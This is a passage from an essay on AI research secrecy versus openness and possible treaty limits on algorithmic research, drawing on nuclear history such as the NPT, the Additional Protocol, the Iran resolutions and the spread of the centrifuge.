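Secrecy helps with only one of those aims. If the engineer's company keeps her method to itself, Chinese companies cannot use it to catch up, but her own company can still train a stronger model than any that exists. That hardly helps someone who wants a halt. Aschenbrenner's security plan does not require the leader to use its lead for safety, and a government that has just spent heavily to protect a lead may not want to give up part of it.

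Secrecy could even make the race faster. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out an old argument from economics. Firms invest more in new ideas when they can keep the profits, so a rule that forced them to share their ideas might reduce their spending on research, while better protection for company secrets should increase it. But secrecy also wastes effort, since each company has to rediscover what the others already know. Bostrom does not think anyone can say in general which effect is larger.

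A race between states adds a further problem, because a government that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is may well overestimate the lead. Muth similarly thinks nuclear secrecy makes talks between nuclear-armed states more opaque.

Aschenbrenner would answer that theft is worse, because it erases the lead between rivals and leaves neither time to be careful. That seems right if secrecy produces a lead of one or two years. If rivals find the same methods within a few months, secrecy gains very little time but still causes the suspicion and extra spending.

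The treaty's supporters also object to the controls on chips, because published improvements would weaken those controls as they would a cap on training. Aschenbrenner could reply that the best methods are no longer published in journals. But if much of the research needs only a few chips, as the estimate Scher cites suggests, scientists outside the leading companies could probably rediscover many of these methods and publish them.

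This is a strong objection to relying on chip controls for decades, but a much weaker one against Buchanan, who claimed only that they would buy some time.

### What openness is good for

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. The large AI companies did a good deal of this when he wrote. An algorithm costs almost nothing to copy, so publishing it lets many more people benefit, and he expected these benefits to be large. One of his examples is self-driving vehicles, which might greatly reduce the road accidents that kill about 1.2 million people a year. Openness also helps an organisation hire, because talented young researchers want to publish and make their names.

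Publication also lets other scientists find mistakes. Aschenbrenner gives an example, although he uses it to support secrecy. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. Enrico Fermi had better measurements in the United States but withheld them, so the Germans could not check Bothe's result against them. Secrecy was useful because Germany's enemies wanted the Germans to stay wrong. But if an AI researcher wrongly concludes that a safety technique works, nearly everyone would want her to find out.

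Another reason safety research needs access to methods is that researchers can't explain why a training method produces a model that deceives its users unless they know what the method is. Bostrom recommends partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a company's safety work and look over its plans. A company could allow this without publishing everything, but it would then decide which outsiders to admit, and it might prefer friendly ones.

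Many supporters of openness mainly fear concentrated power. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, arguing that if everyone has powerful AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found that safety researchers were divided over openness at the time and that many of them had the same fear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun making the stronger claim that closed AI systems controlling what everyone reads and watches are more dangerous than any misuse of open ones. LeCun was talking about releasing AI systems that anyone can download and run, which is a bigger step than publishing a paper on how to train them.

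Openness does not always spread power, though. Bostrom points out that if everyone knows the same algorithms, the developer with the most computing will usually be ahead. Computing roughly follows existing wealth, and governments have some control over it, so power over AI would roughly follow existing power. But suppose success depends on one last idea that plenty of people have enough computing to use. If everything else is public, anyone might have that idea, including a very small group.

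Suppose one project has 1,000 researchers and a hundred projects have 10 each. If all research is open, each project's chance of making the final discovery first is roughly proportional to its size, so the small projects together have a 50 percent chance. If all research is closed, each project has to make every discovery itself, and Bostrom expects a large project's advantage to grow faster than its size. If the chance rises with the square of the size, the small projects together have about a 1 percent chance. Openness therefore makes it more likely that a group nobody was watching wins instead of the biggest company.

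His main worry is that openness makes the race closer. If an AI system is finished except for six more months of safety work, a developer with a long lead can do that work, but one whose competitors all have the same methods may lose its lead by doing it. With enough competitors, at least one will probably skip it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

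Bostrom doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as some people hope, partly because developers who share code may also share its flaws. He concludes that small steps toward openness are probably good in the near term but could make very advanced AI harder to control.

### When publication helps an attacker

Computer security researchers have a long tradition of publishing dangerous knowledge, such as flaws they find in software. Criminals can learn from what is published, but the program's maker can also write a patch that protects everyone who installs it, so publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. AI researchers adopted some of the conclusions from the debate over this practice. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that they did so too quickly, because we can't assume that publishing AI research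 also helps defenders more.

They say the balance depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge anyway. In the engineer's case, neither clearly tips the balance.

No patch can stop a cheaper training method from working. Defenders can use the method too, for example to train a system that detects cyberattacks, but that helps only against harms they can detect and block. A second developer having the same method would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that escaped its developer's control.

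The possibility of independent discovery favours publication. If a hostile laboratory would find the method six months later anyway, keeping it secret gains six months, and everyone else goes without it for that time. Secrecy gains much more if the laboratory would need ten years to find it. Nobody knows in advance how long it would take, and the same scientists may know of some methods that are almost obvious and others that nobody else is close to finding.

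Shevlane and Dafoe therefore do not support a general rule for or against publishing. They recommend that AI researchers borrow ideas from a range of neighbouring fields and then work out their own policy. That is sensible advice, but it gives little guidance to an editor deciding whether to publish a particular paper.

### The damage vague rules can do

Restrictions on research can also stop harmless work. Muth argues that the "born secret" reading of American nuclear law, taken literally, could make a criminal of a professor who draws a crude diagram of a bomb on a blackboard, even if every student could find a better one in the library. He also mentions a 1982 University of Toronto study of fusion plasmas, which he thinks an American university might have been too nervous to publish. Researchers who are unsure what the law forbids tend to avoid anything close to it, so some research will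 not happen even if nobody is ever prosecuted.

An AI rule could have the same effect. In *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI* (The National Interest, 2024), Anthony De Luca-Baratta and Josh Curtis want the president to bar federally funded researchers from publishing or sharing code for advanced algorithms with possible combat uses unless the Commerce Department grants a waiver. Registered American researchers could still discuss the work on a closed platform. The proposal mainly targets algorithms that direct swarms and can exercise "analytical judgment".

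It is hard to say what that phrase excludes. For example, a program that coordinates rescue drones after an earthquake also directs a swarm and has to judge what the drones detect. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis recognize the problem, since they want a task force to define the dangerous research precisely. The MIRI draft's phrase "materially advance toward ASI" is similarly hard to pin down, and because the draft also bans teaching, a mistake about what the phrase covers could put a lecturer in breach of the law.

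Supporters of openness often cite a story told by Marc Andreessen as evidence that the danger is real. He met Biden administration officials in May 2024 and came away "very scared", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He described the meetings that December on a Free Press podcast, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said officials told him not to fund AI start-ups because the government meant to limit the technology to a few large companies under its control. When he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War, that those areas had disappeared from public view, and that it could do the same to the mathematics behind AI.

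No one has published a record of the conversation. TechCrunch noted that it was not known whom Andreessen had met or how the others remembered the conversation, and that the administration's public measures were milder than what he described. He also had a political interest, since he had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Donald Trump. The Free Press disclosed that he had been a small early investor in it.

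Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had also attended meetings with the administration, later disputed the part about a few favoured companies. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. His denial did not cover the remark about physics. When Klein raised Andreessen's criticism with Buchanan in 2025, Buchanan talked about chips and the AI Safety Institute but also did not mention physics. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, called the account "True" in March 2026. Sacks's agreement adds little evidence, because he had not worked for Biden.

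Andreessen's earlier account sounds less alarming. In July 2024, in remarks that appear in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, he and his business partner Ben Horowitz said they had met Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. They complained that the White House thought start-ups would not matter because only a few companies would be able to build big models. An official could make that prediction about the market without planning to forbid anything. Andreessen may have misremembered this prediction as a threat, or he may be describing a different meeting at which somebody did make a threat.

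Even if an official said exactly what Andreessen remembers, that account of the history is exaggerated. The Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data covers information about nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate energy. That is a lot, but much less than whole branches of physics.

### What nobody can take back

The treaty's supporters answer the case for openness by arguing that publication is permanent. A government that keeps a method secret this year can release it next year if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't undo publication, because people all over the world will have copies. Peter Barnett's warning about waiting too long to restrict AI applies here too.

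Supporters of openness can answer that secrecy may also have permanent effects. If one company or government reaches superintelligence in secret, it might become too powerful for anyone to force it to share afterwards. Scher and colleagues would avoid this by stopping that company as well, but this depends on every important country joining and obeying the treaty. If open research alone stops, a secret project gets the lead that people like LeCun and Musk feared.

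## What international nuclear rules say about research

Scher and colleagues cite mostly American precedents for limits on research, such as the Atomic Energy Act and the rules on patent secrecy. An international precedent would help them more, because a treaty would also have to bind other countries. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear laboratories, but the agency mostly asks governments to report research. The UN Security Council, not the IAEA, ordered Iran to stop its enrichment research.

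### The right to peaceful research

Nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The five members that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals. The others promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material.

They wanted something in return, and Article IV was part of what they got. It gives all members an "inalienable right" to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, according to the *Text of the Treaty* published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Members also promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information. Acton describes this promise, along with one to work toward disarmament, as compensation for a treaty that treats its members unequally.

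The right to research has limits, because members must also obey Articles I and II. These forbid the five nuclear powers from helping other countries build a bomb, and forbid the other countries from building one or seeking help to do so. Neither article mentions research, so if a Norwegian physicist worked out on paper how a bomb would explode, it is unclear whether Norway would have broken its promise not to "manufacture" one. Acton says that most governments consider this promise the only limit on their nuclear activities, while the US government reads the treaty more strictly.

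Research on cheaper enrichment is easier to defend than bomb design, because a government could say the work was for its power stations and cite Article IV. Many governments still care about their right under that article. In April 2025, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, most of them developing countries, submitted a working paper titled *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy*.

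Amending the treaty to ban such research would be very hard. A majority of all members would have to agree, including all five nuclear powers and every member with a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. Even then, the amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it.

The MIRI draft on AI borrows some of the NPT's language. Article I of the NPT forbids a nuclear power to "assist, encourage, or induce" another country to make a bomb, and the MIRI draft forbids a state to assist or encourage Banned Research. But the NPT applies these words to weapons, and its Article IV protects peaceful research.

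### Research that states must declare

Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material that governments had declared. They therefore missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then negotiated the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that give inspectors more information and access.

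Countries can decline to sign an Additional Protocol, which Mayhew (2023) calls a voluntary instrument. By Acton's count, 118 of the NPT's 184 members without nuclear weapons had one in force in 2014. A paper from NTI discusses whether the countries that have stayed out are right to regard it as optional. Iran has treated it as optional, signing in 2003, applying it provisionally and then suspending it.

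Three provisions of the protocol deal with research on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from the conversion and enrichment of uranium to the treatment of waste.

| Provision | Research covered | What the government must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2.a.(i) | Work without nuclear material that the government funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf, in any country | Describe it in general terms and say where it happens |
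| Article 2.a.(x) | Planned research, as part of approved ten-year plans for the fuel cycle | Provide the general plans |
| Article 2.b.(i) | Other work in the country without nuclear material, but only on enrichment, reprocessing and certain radioactive wastes | Make "every reasonable effort" to describe it and say where it happens |

The protocol's articles on current research cover only work without nuclear material because the older safeguards agreements already require governments to declare their uranium and plutonium. Before the protocol, a laboratory could have developed much of a laser enrichment system by practising on another metal, and inspectors would have had no right to be told.

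Article 18 limits the duty to work "specifically related" to developing a process or system, and excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research" as well as medical and agricultural applications. Suppose a professor measures which colours of light a uranium atom absorbs, and an engineer uses her results to design a machine that separates isotopes. The engineer's work clearly belongs in the declaration, but the professor can argue that hers is basic science. The protocol doesn't define "basic", so governments have to decide for themselves what counts.

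A government meets the protocol's requirement by declaring the engineer's project. Its first declaration is due within 180 days, and updates are due every May. If the declaration leaves a question open, the government gets a chance to explain, and inspectors can then ask to visit the laboratory. The protocol doesn't let them order the engineer to stop, even if his machine would make enrichment ten times cheaper. An American government analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, likewise describes the research provision as a requirement to report general information.

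The nuclear powers report less than other countries. Under the version the UK accepted, Britain declares its fuel-cycle research only if it is done for or with a country without nuclear weapons, or is otherwise relevant to one. The United States can exclude activities for reasons of national security. An AI treaty would need nearly the opposite arrangement, because the countries with the most advanced research would have to accept the tightest limits.

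### Why private research got a weaker rule

Companies do most of the leading AI research, so the protocol's weaker rule for private work matters more for AI than it did for enrichment. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces how governments arrived at that rule.

The IAEA staff's first draft would have required governments to describe all fuel-cycle research they knew of, public or private. Germany objected that many companies and institutes planned and paid for their own research, and that most of it needed no registration or licence. Japan said governments could not guarantee that information from private companies was correct. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to drop the requirement to report research that did not involve nuclear material.

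Other governments tried to keep a single strong rule. The United States and most other speakers opposed a separate, weaker clause for private research, but the committee's chairman put one in the next draft and nobody objected to moving it. Britain said governments would have to understand "every reasonable effort" as a serious obligation. Mexico objected that the phrase was vague enough to create loopholes, but the chairman answered that it implied a very serious effort, and the phrase stayed.

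Rosenthal and colleagues describe the choice as one between a much weaker protocol and a large expansion of state control over private business. The negotiators compromised, but governments still would not promise to know about all enrichment research in their own countries. Under the MIRI draft, governments would agree to know about private AI research and also to stop some of it.

The same negotiations offer supporters of such a treaty some encouragement. When a few governments wanted to make their duties subject to national law, the IAEA's staff answered that a country cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Germany had earlier wanted such a condition itself, but it came to accept that most countries would have to change their laws to fit the protocol. Governments could have removed the obstacles posed by company privacy and the lack of a licensing system if they had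 wanted to badly enough.

### South Korea's laser experiments

South Korea's protocol came into force in February 2004. That August, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without the government's knowledge.

The experiments produced about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to about 10 percent on average and 77 percent at most. It contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb, more than a million times as much.

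Inspectors investigated the experiments and earlier undeclared work that included separating a tiny quantity of plutonium. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the failure to report these activities a matter of serious concern. The Board of Governors agreed in November 2004, but noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It did not formally find South Korea in noncompliance or refer it to the Security Council.

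South Korea violated its safeguards agreement by hiding the uranium and what its scientists did with it. If the government had declared both, the agreement would have allowed the experiments. South Korea had also promised not to possess enrichment facilities in a 1992 declaration with North Korea, but that declaration was not an IAEA rule.

A small experiment can also easily escape notice. In this case, the government disclosed the enrichment only after four years, while preparing its declarations under the new protocol. A duty to report can therefore reveal something that inspectors have missed, as long as the government is honest. Acton notes that the IAEA also used openly available information in its South Korean investigation. If governments kept all enrichment research secret, inspectors would lose some of those leads.

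### What suppliers may share

Governments have been more willing to restrict the sharing of nuclear technology than the research that produces it. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device after misusing technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven governments began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 members by 2016, including Russia and China.

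Unlike a treaty, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding. Members apply them through their own laws, and each government decides for itself whether to grant an export licence (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The group describes cooperation as the principle and restriction as the exception.

Members control technical knowledge as well as equipment. According to a version of the rules published by the South African government, know-how directly associated with a listed item should get as much scrutiny as the item itself, as far as national law permits. The rules exempt information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". A centrifuge company therefore needs a licence to send unpublished rotor drawings abroad, but not to send a physics journal article.

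Whether a scientist may publish something for the first time depends on the law of her own country, not on the exemption for public information. Some governments have gone further in small groups. In 1960, for example, four Western governments reached an understanding to keep their centrifuge research secret. The suppliers' guidelines contain no such rule for all members.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016) sets special rules for enrichment technology. A buyer must meet six conditions, including full compliance with the NPT, and sellers of proven technology should avoid handing over the knowledge needed to design and manufacture it. Urenco, a European consortium, supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France on these terms. Under this arrangement, which Acton calls a "black box," the operators run the machines without learning their classified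 design details.

The rule for new enrichment methods, such as laser enrichment, is permissive. Companies and countries may develop a method alone or jointly if nobody had shown by the end of 2008 that it could enrich uranium on a significant scale. The stricter terms apply to transfers of the resulting equipment only when somebody is about to deploy a prototype, a system that tests whether the process could work on a large scale. The guidelines therefore give more freedom to research that could make enrichment much cheaper than to the sale of a forty-year-old centrifuge design.

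A sensible reason for this is that nobody knows whether a method works until someone has built a prototype, and most new enrichment methods have failed commercially. The same uncertainty makes it hard to decide early which AI methods to restrict. But waiting for a prototype is safer with enrichment, because someone still has to build a plant after the prototype succeeds. Once an AI developer has successfully tested a better training method, it can use that method in its next large training run.

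The Nuclear Suppliers Group does mention research in a second set of rules, the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, which covers equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Suppliers should not transfer listed items to a country without nuclear weapons for use in a "nuclear explosive activity", which includes research on nuclear explosives. This rule applies to suppliers, so a country that studies bomb design with its own computers does not cause a breach of it, though the country may be breaking other promises.

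### The orders to Iran

The strongest international limits on nuclear research applied to Iran. In 2005 the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance, after Iran had hidden enrichment work from inspectors for years. In July 2006 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1696, demanding that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing activities, "including research and development". Resolution 1737 repeated the order that December and added sanctions. The IAEA was responsible for checking whether Iran complied.

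Resolution 1737 also called on all countries to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its development of missiles to deliver nuclear weapons. This is probably the closest international counterpart to the ban on teaching in the MIRI draft. It was weaker because the Council "called on" governments to act rather than ordering them to, and because it applied only to Iranians.

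Iran argued that the Council was violating its rights under Article IV and continued enriching. It had a few hundred centrifuges when the Council first acted and about 19,000 by 2013. The sanctions badly hurt the economy and helped bring Iran to negotiations, but Iran continued the research the Council had ordered it to stop.

The agreement that followed in July 2015 worked better for a while. Iran accepted limits in return for relief from sanctions. Acton lists caps on the number and type of centrifuges, on stockpiles of enriched uranium and on how far Iran could enrich it, and says some provisions were the first of their kind, such as monitoring of uranium mines. The limits on research were unusually detailed:

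- For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced centrifuge designs with uranium, in small numbers, and could not accumulate enriched uranium from the tests.
- For ten years, it could do no research on other ways of enriching uranium, which ruled out lasers.
- For fifteen years, it could do no research on reprocessing, apart from work on medical and industrial isotopes, or on the metallurgy of uranium and plutonium.
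- It promised, with no end date, not to do certain kinds of work that could contribute to designing a bomb.

The last item included developing or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. Iran thus agreed not to run a certain kind of program, even on a computer it was allowed to own. That makes the clause the nearest nuclear precedent for a ban on algorithmic research. The agreement also banned certain explosive detonation systems and high-speed cameras suited to weapons work, but Iran could ask for permission to use these for other purposes, an option it did not have for the computer models.

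This clause banned a kind of calculation, but the parties never agreed on how to enforce it or who would look for violations. In 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said his agency's tools for checking compliance were limited and asked the parties to clarify what they wanted. Russia argued that the IAEA had no mandate to check.

The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits a year later, and in September 2019 it stopped observing those on centrifuge research. France, Germany and Britain later complained that this research was giving Iran knowledge it could not lose. If Iran had returned to the agreement, it could have dismantled the machines and shipped out the uranium, but its engineers would still have known how to build better centrifuges.

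### After the sanctions returned

The Security Council had endorsed the 2015 agreement in resolution 2231, which ended the earlier resolutions. Any party to the agreement could start the process of restoring them by complaining of a serious breach. They would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to prevent it, and a permanent member could veto that vote.

France, Germany and Britain made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. The Council did not pass a resolution to continue the relief, and a last attempt by Russia and China to delay the process failed. According to the three European governments and the United States, the earlier resolutions came back into force on 27 September, New York time. If they are right, Iran is again required to suspend all enrichment research.

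Iran, Russia and China say the resolutions never came back into force. They argue that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and had not followed the agreement's dispute procedure, so their complaint had no legal effect. In October 2025 the three governments told the UN that resolution 2231 and all its restrictions had expired on schedule on October 18.

I will not try to settle the legal argument here, and it matters less than it might seem

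Even a clear legal answer would have changed little in practice. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025, and Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA. At the end of the year inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and did not know what had become of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. They could not check whether a few scientists were working on a better centrifuge. Enforcing the order effectively would also have required help from Russia and China, which did not accept that it existed.

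### Where the rules fit among Acton's strategies

Acton distinguishes three types of policy that a country can adopt toward a new nuclear technology. "Develop and deny" means refusing to share it, which was American policy on all nuclear technology from 1946 to 1954. "Develop and disseminate" means selling it under inspection, and "desist and discourage" means forgoing it and urging others to do the same.

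Most of the international rules fit the "develop and disseminate" approach. The United States adopted this approach after 1953, when President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Article IV of the NPT contains the promise to share, and safeguards and the Additional Protocol help keep recipients from using what they get for weapons. The IAEA's response to South Korea also fits, because the agency was enforcing the duty to declare rather than a ban on lasers.

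Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sell reactors fairly freely to countries under inspection, but they try to sell enrichment plants without the knowledge needed to copy them. Acton points out that Russia and the countries behind Urenco have a policy of not selling enrichment technology, except to a few buyers.

None of the general rules includes "desist and discourage", in which a country gives something up to set an example for others. The main example is American policy on reprocessing, which President Ford began in 1976 with a temporary moratorium and President Carter extended indefinitely. France, Japan, Russia and Britain kept reprocessing, which shows that other countries may not follow such an example.

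Acton's three types describe what countries decide about their own technology, so Iran does not fit neatly into any of them. The Council's orders resembled "desist and discourage", except that Iran had no choice. It had to stop while the Council's five permanent members kept their own enrichment programmes. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran instead gave up some research for a fixed time in return for trade.

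The main proposals for AI fit the same categories. Aschenbrenner's plan to keep American methods from China is "develop and deny". Scher and colleagues propose a version of "desist and discourage" in which the leading countries go first and legal duties replace discouragement. No general nuclear rule has applied that approach to research.

### What an AI treaty could borrow

The Additional Protocol is a fairly good model for a first step. Governments could agree to declare which laboratories work on more efficient training, with a general description and a yearly update, and could leave out basic science. They could start with work they fund themselves. But the protocol's weak rule for private research would have to be strengthened, because an AI declaration covering only government projects would miss nearly all the important work.

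Such a declaration would also be more sensitive than a nuclear one. A rival learns little about how to build a centrifuge from knowing that a laboratory studies them, but it could learn from a company's research topics which training methods the company thinks will work. Governments would have to keep the descriptions general enough to protect the company's secrets and specific enough to be useful.

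The Iranian case shows that negotiators can write specific limits on research, including a ban on a type of computer model, and that a government may accept them if it gets enough in return. But the Security Council could not impose such limits on the United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI, because both are permanent members and could veto any resolution against themselves. They would have to agree to restrict their own research, which neither had to do when the Council restricted Iran's.

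In 1946 the United States proposed a worldwide ban on one kind of nuclear research. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would have had the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and both countries continued designing bombs.

Governments never adopted limits on nuclear research, but this does not show that research limits are unworkable. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting them is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both are rare and give off radiation. Controlling these materials worked reasonably well, so governments had less need to restrict research. If better algorithms make controlling chips a poor way to limit AI, governments will face a problem that the NPT's negotiators could mostly avoid.

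Governments have also changed their minds about what inspection is possible. The American report behind the Baruch Plan concluded that inspection alone could not make a ban on atomic weapons secure, yet within a few decades most countries had IAEA inspectors in their nuclear plants. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting AI verification with a limited system that governments can expand. But his proposal concerns chips and large training runs. He does not describe how governments could similarly move from inspecting machines to restricting ideas, and the nuclear countries never made that move.

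## Did secrecy slow the spread of nuclear methods?

No general treaty stopped nuclear research, but scientists and governments have kept parts of it secret since 1939. They rarely expected the secrets to last. *Dreams of Declassification* (Kleemans, 2023) quotes officials who wrote in 1948 that any scientifically competent enemy could eventually work out a hidden fact for itself, and that once it had, secrecy would only hamper the people who practised it and their friends. At best, then, secrecy delays the spread of knowledge, and the nuclear record gives some idea of how long the delay can be.

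### The physicists who stopped publishing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. In January 1939 chemists in Berlin reported that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, realised that a bomb might be possible if the splitting released enough spare neutrons. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, and suggested that physicists keep the finding secret if they detected these neutrons.

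Joliot's group found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and his colleagues had found them too, and offered to hold back their papers if everyone else did the same. British physicists were willing. Joliot replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported related work. On 22 April his group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split nucleus (the true figure is about 2.5). Within days, physicists in Hamburg and Göttingen had written to the German authorities about the possible uses of uranium. Szilard's group in New York gave up and published as well.

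Joliot's refusal to withhold his results probably mattered less than Szilard feared. Several laboratories had made the same discovery within weeks of each other, and German scientists had been the ones to discover fission, so secrecy might have gained a few months.

The second attempt to restrict publication went better. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission during 1939. By the summer of 1940 much of Europe was at war, and when two physicists in California announced the discovery of element 93, a step on the way to plutonium, that June, the British government protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then organised a review committee. American journal editors sent the committee their papers on fission, and it advised them which to hold back. Papers kept their original submission dates so that physicists would not lose credit for discoveries published later.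 The scheme was voluntary, but nearly everyone complied. Journals published many of the withheld papers in 1946.

It is hard to say how much secrecy kept from Germany. The physicist Louis Turner withheld a paper suggesting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new material that would split easily. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a very similar idea to the German army that July.

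Enrico Fermi's unpublished graphite measurements are the usual example of successful secrecy. On this account, the Germans would have built a graphite reactor if Fermi had published, but Bothe's mistake left them dependent on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers later attacked.

Historians such as Mark Walker doubt this. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled Bothe's graphite, and told the army. Army officials decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much and that they could use heavy water instead. If that is right, they already knew what Fermi's paper would have shown. Reading it might still have persuaded them to spend the money, but Germany never gave its uranium project nearly as many resources as the United States gave its own.

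The lack of publications could also reveal secret work. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had published in 1940. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Without access to any secret information, he concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported the same thing.

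### Rediscovery in the Netherlands

In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, which explained the basic principles of the bomb without the engineering. A young Dutch physicist, Jacob Kistemaker, had the report for one night and read it straight through. He later recalled seeing American secrecy as a challenge to overcome.

Kistemaker wanted to build a calutron, a machine that separates uranium isotopes by bending their paths in a magnetic field. When he asked its American inventor whether any details could be released, he learned that the calutron was one of the most secret parts of the bomb project. He started work in Amsterdam in 1947 but was held up by sudden electrical discharges from the high-voltage source. Early in 1953 his group stopped them with specially curved steel caps. The United States declassified much of the calutron that February but kept the caps secret.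 An American visitor remarked, "Ah, you found it," on seeing the Dutch version.

The group took about six years to produce its first milligrams of enriched uranium. Secrecy must have slowed the group, but so did the difficulty of the engineering, and Kleemans does not try to separate the two effects. He does correct the Dutch belief that their success forced the Americans to declassify. American officials mostly cared about their lead over the Soviet Union, and by then a few milligrams made no difference to that lead.

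### How the centrifuge reached the West

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 collect near the wall, so the gas nearer the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. A single machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many of them in a cascade, with each stage feeding the next.

American engineers tried centrifuges during the war, but the machines kept breaking down. They turned to gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of electricity. Captured German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union, including Gernot Zippe, developed a better centrifuge, a light vertical machine that spun on a pin.

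The Soviet government let Zippe go home in 1956. In April 1957 he went to Amsterdam for a symposium on isotope separation, even though its organiser, Kistemaker, had never heard of him and had turned down his application. Zippe found he knew far more than the speakers did. He talked to Kistemaker privately for two hours, and within days the Dutch had dropped their heavy horizontal centrifuges for light vertical ones.

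In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired Zippe to reproduce his Soviet work at the University of Virginia in an unclassified project. Any effort to keep the modern centrifuge secret was therefore starting late, because the Soviet Union had already developed it and Zippe, its co-inventor, was describing it freely.

### What the Atomic Energy Commission expected

In February 1960, analysts at Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated how easily other countries could use centrifuges to make a bomb. They concluded that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. It would fit in a modest-sized building and need about 4 megawatts of power, while a diffusion plant needed hundreds or perhaps thousands.

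Union Carbide then built its own cascade. A team of no more than 15 people had it working within 15 months, at 80 percent efficiency, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). In 1964 the company revised its estimates and added a comparison of how long each type of country would need with and without technical knowledge of the American work.

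| Type of country | Examples in 1964 | 1960 estimate | 1964, without American knowledge | 1964, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Sweden, Japan, West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry | Brazil, India, Israel | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | 8 years, with outside help | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

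On these figures, keeping the American work secret would delay an industrial country by about three years and a moderately industrial one by about two. The least industrial countries needed the knowledge, the advisers and the equipment together, so withholding any one of the three might stop them completely. The 1964 estimates for countries working alone are longer than the 1960 estimates, even though Union Carbide's engineers had succeeded quickly. Government censors removed much of the full study, and the reasons for the longer estimates are not public.

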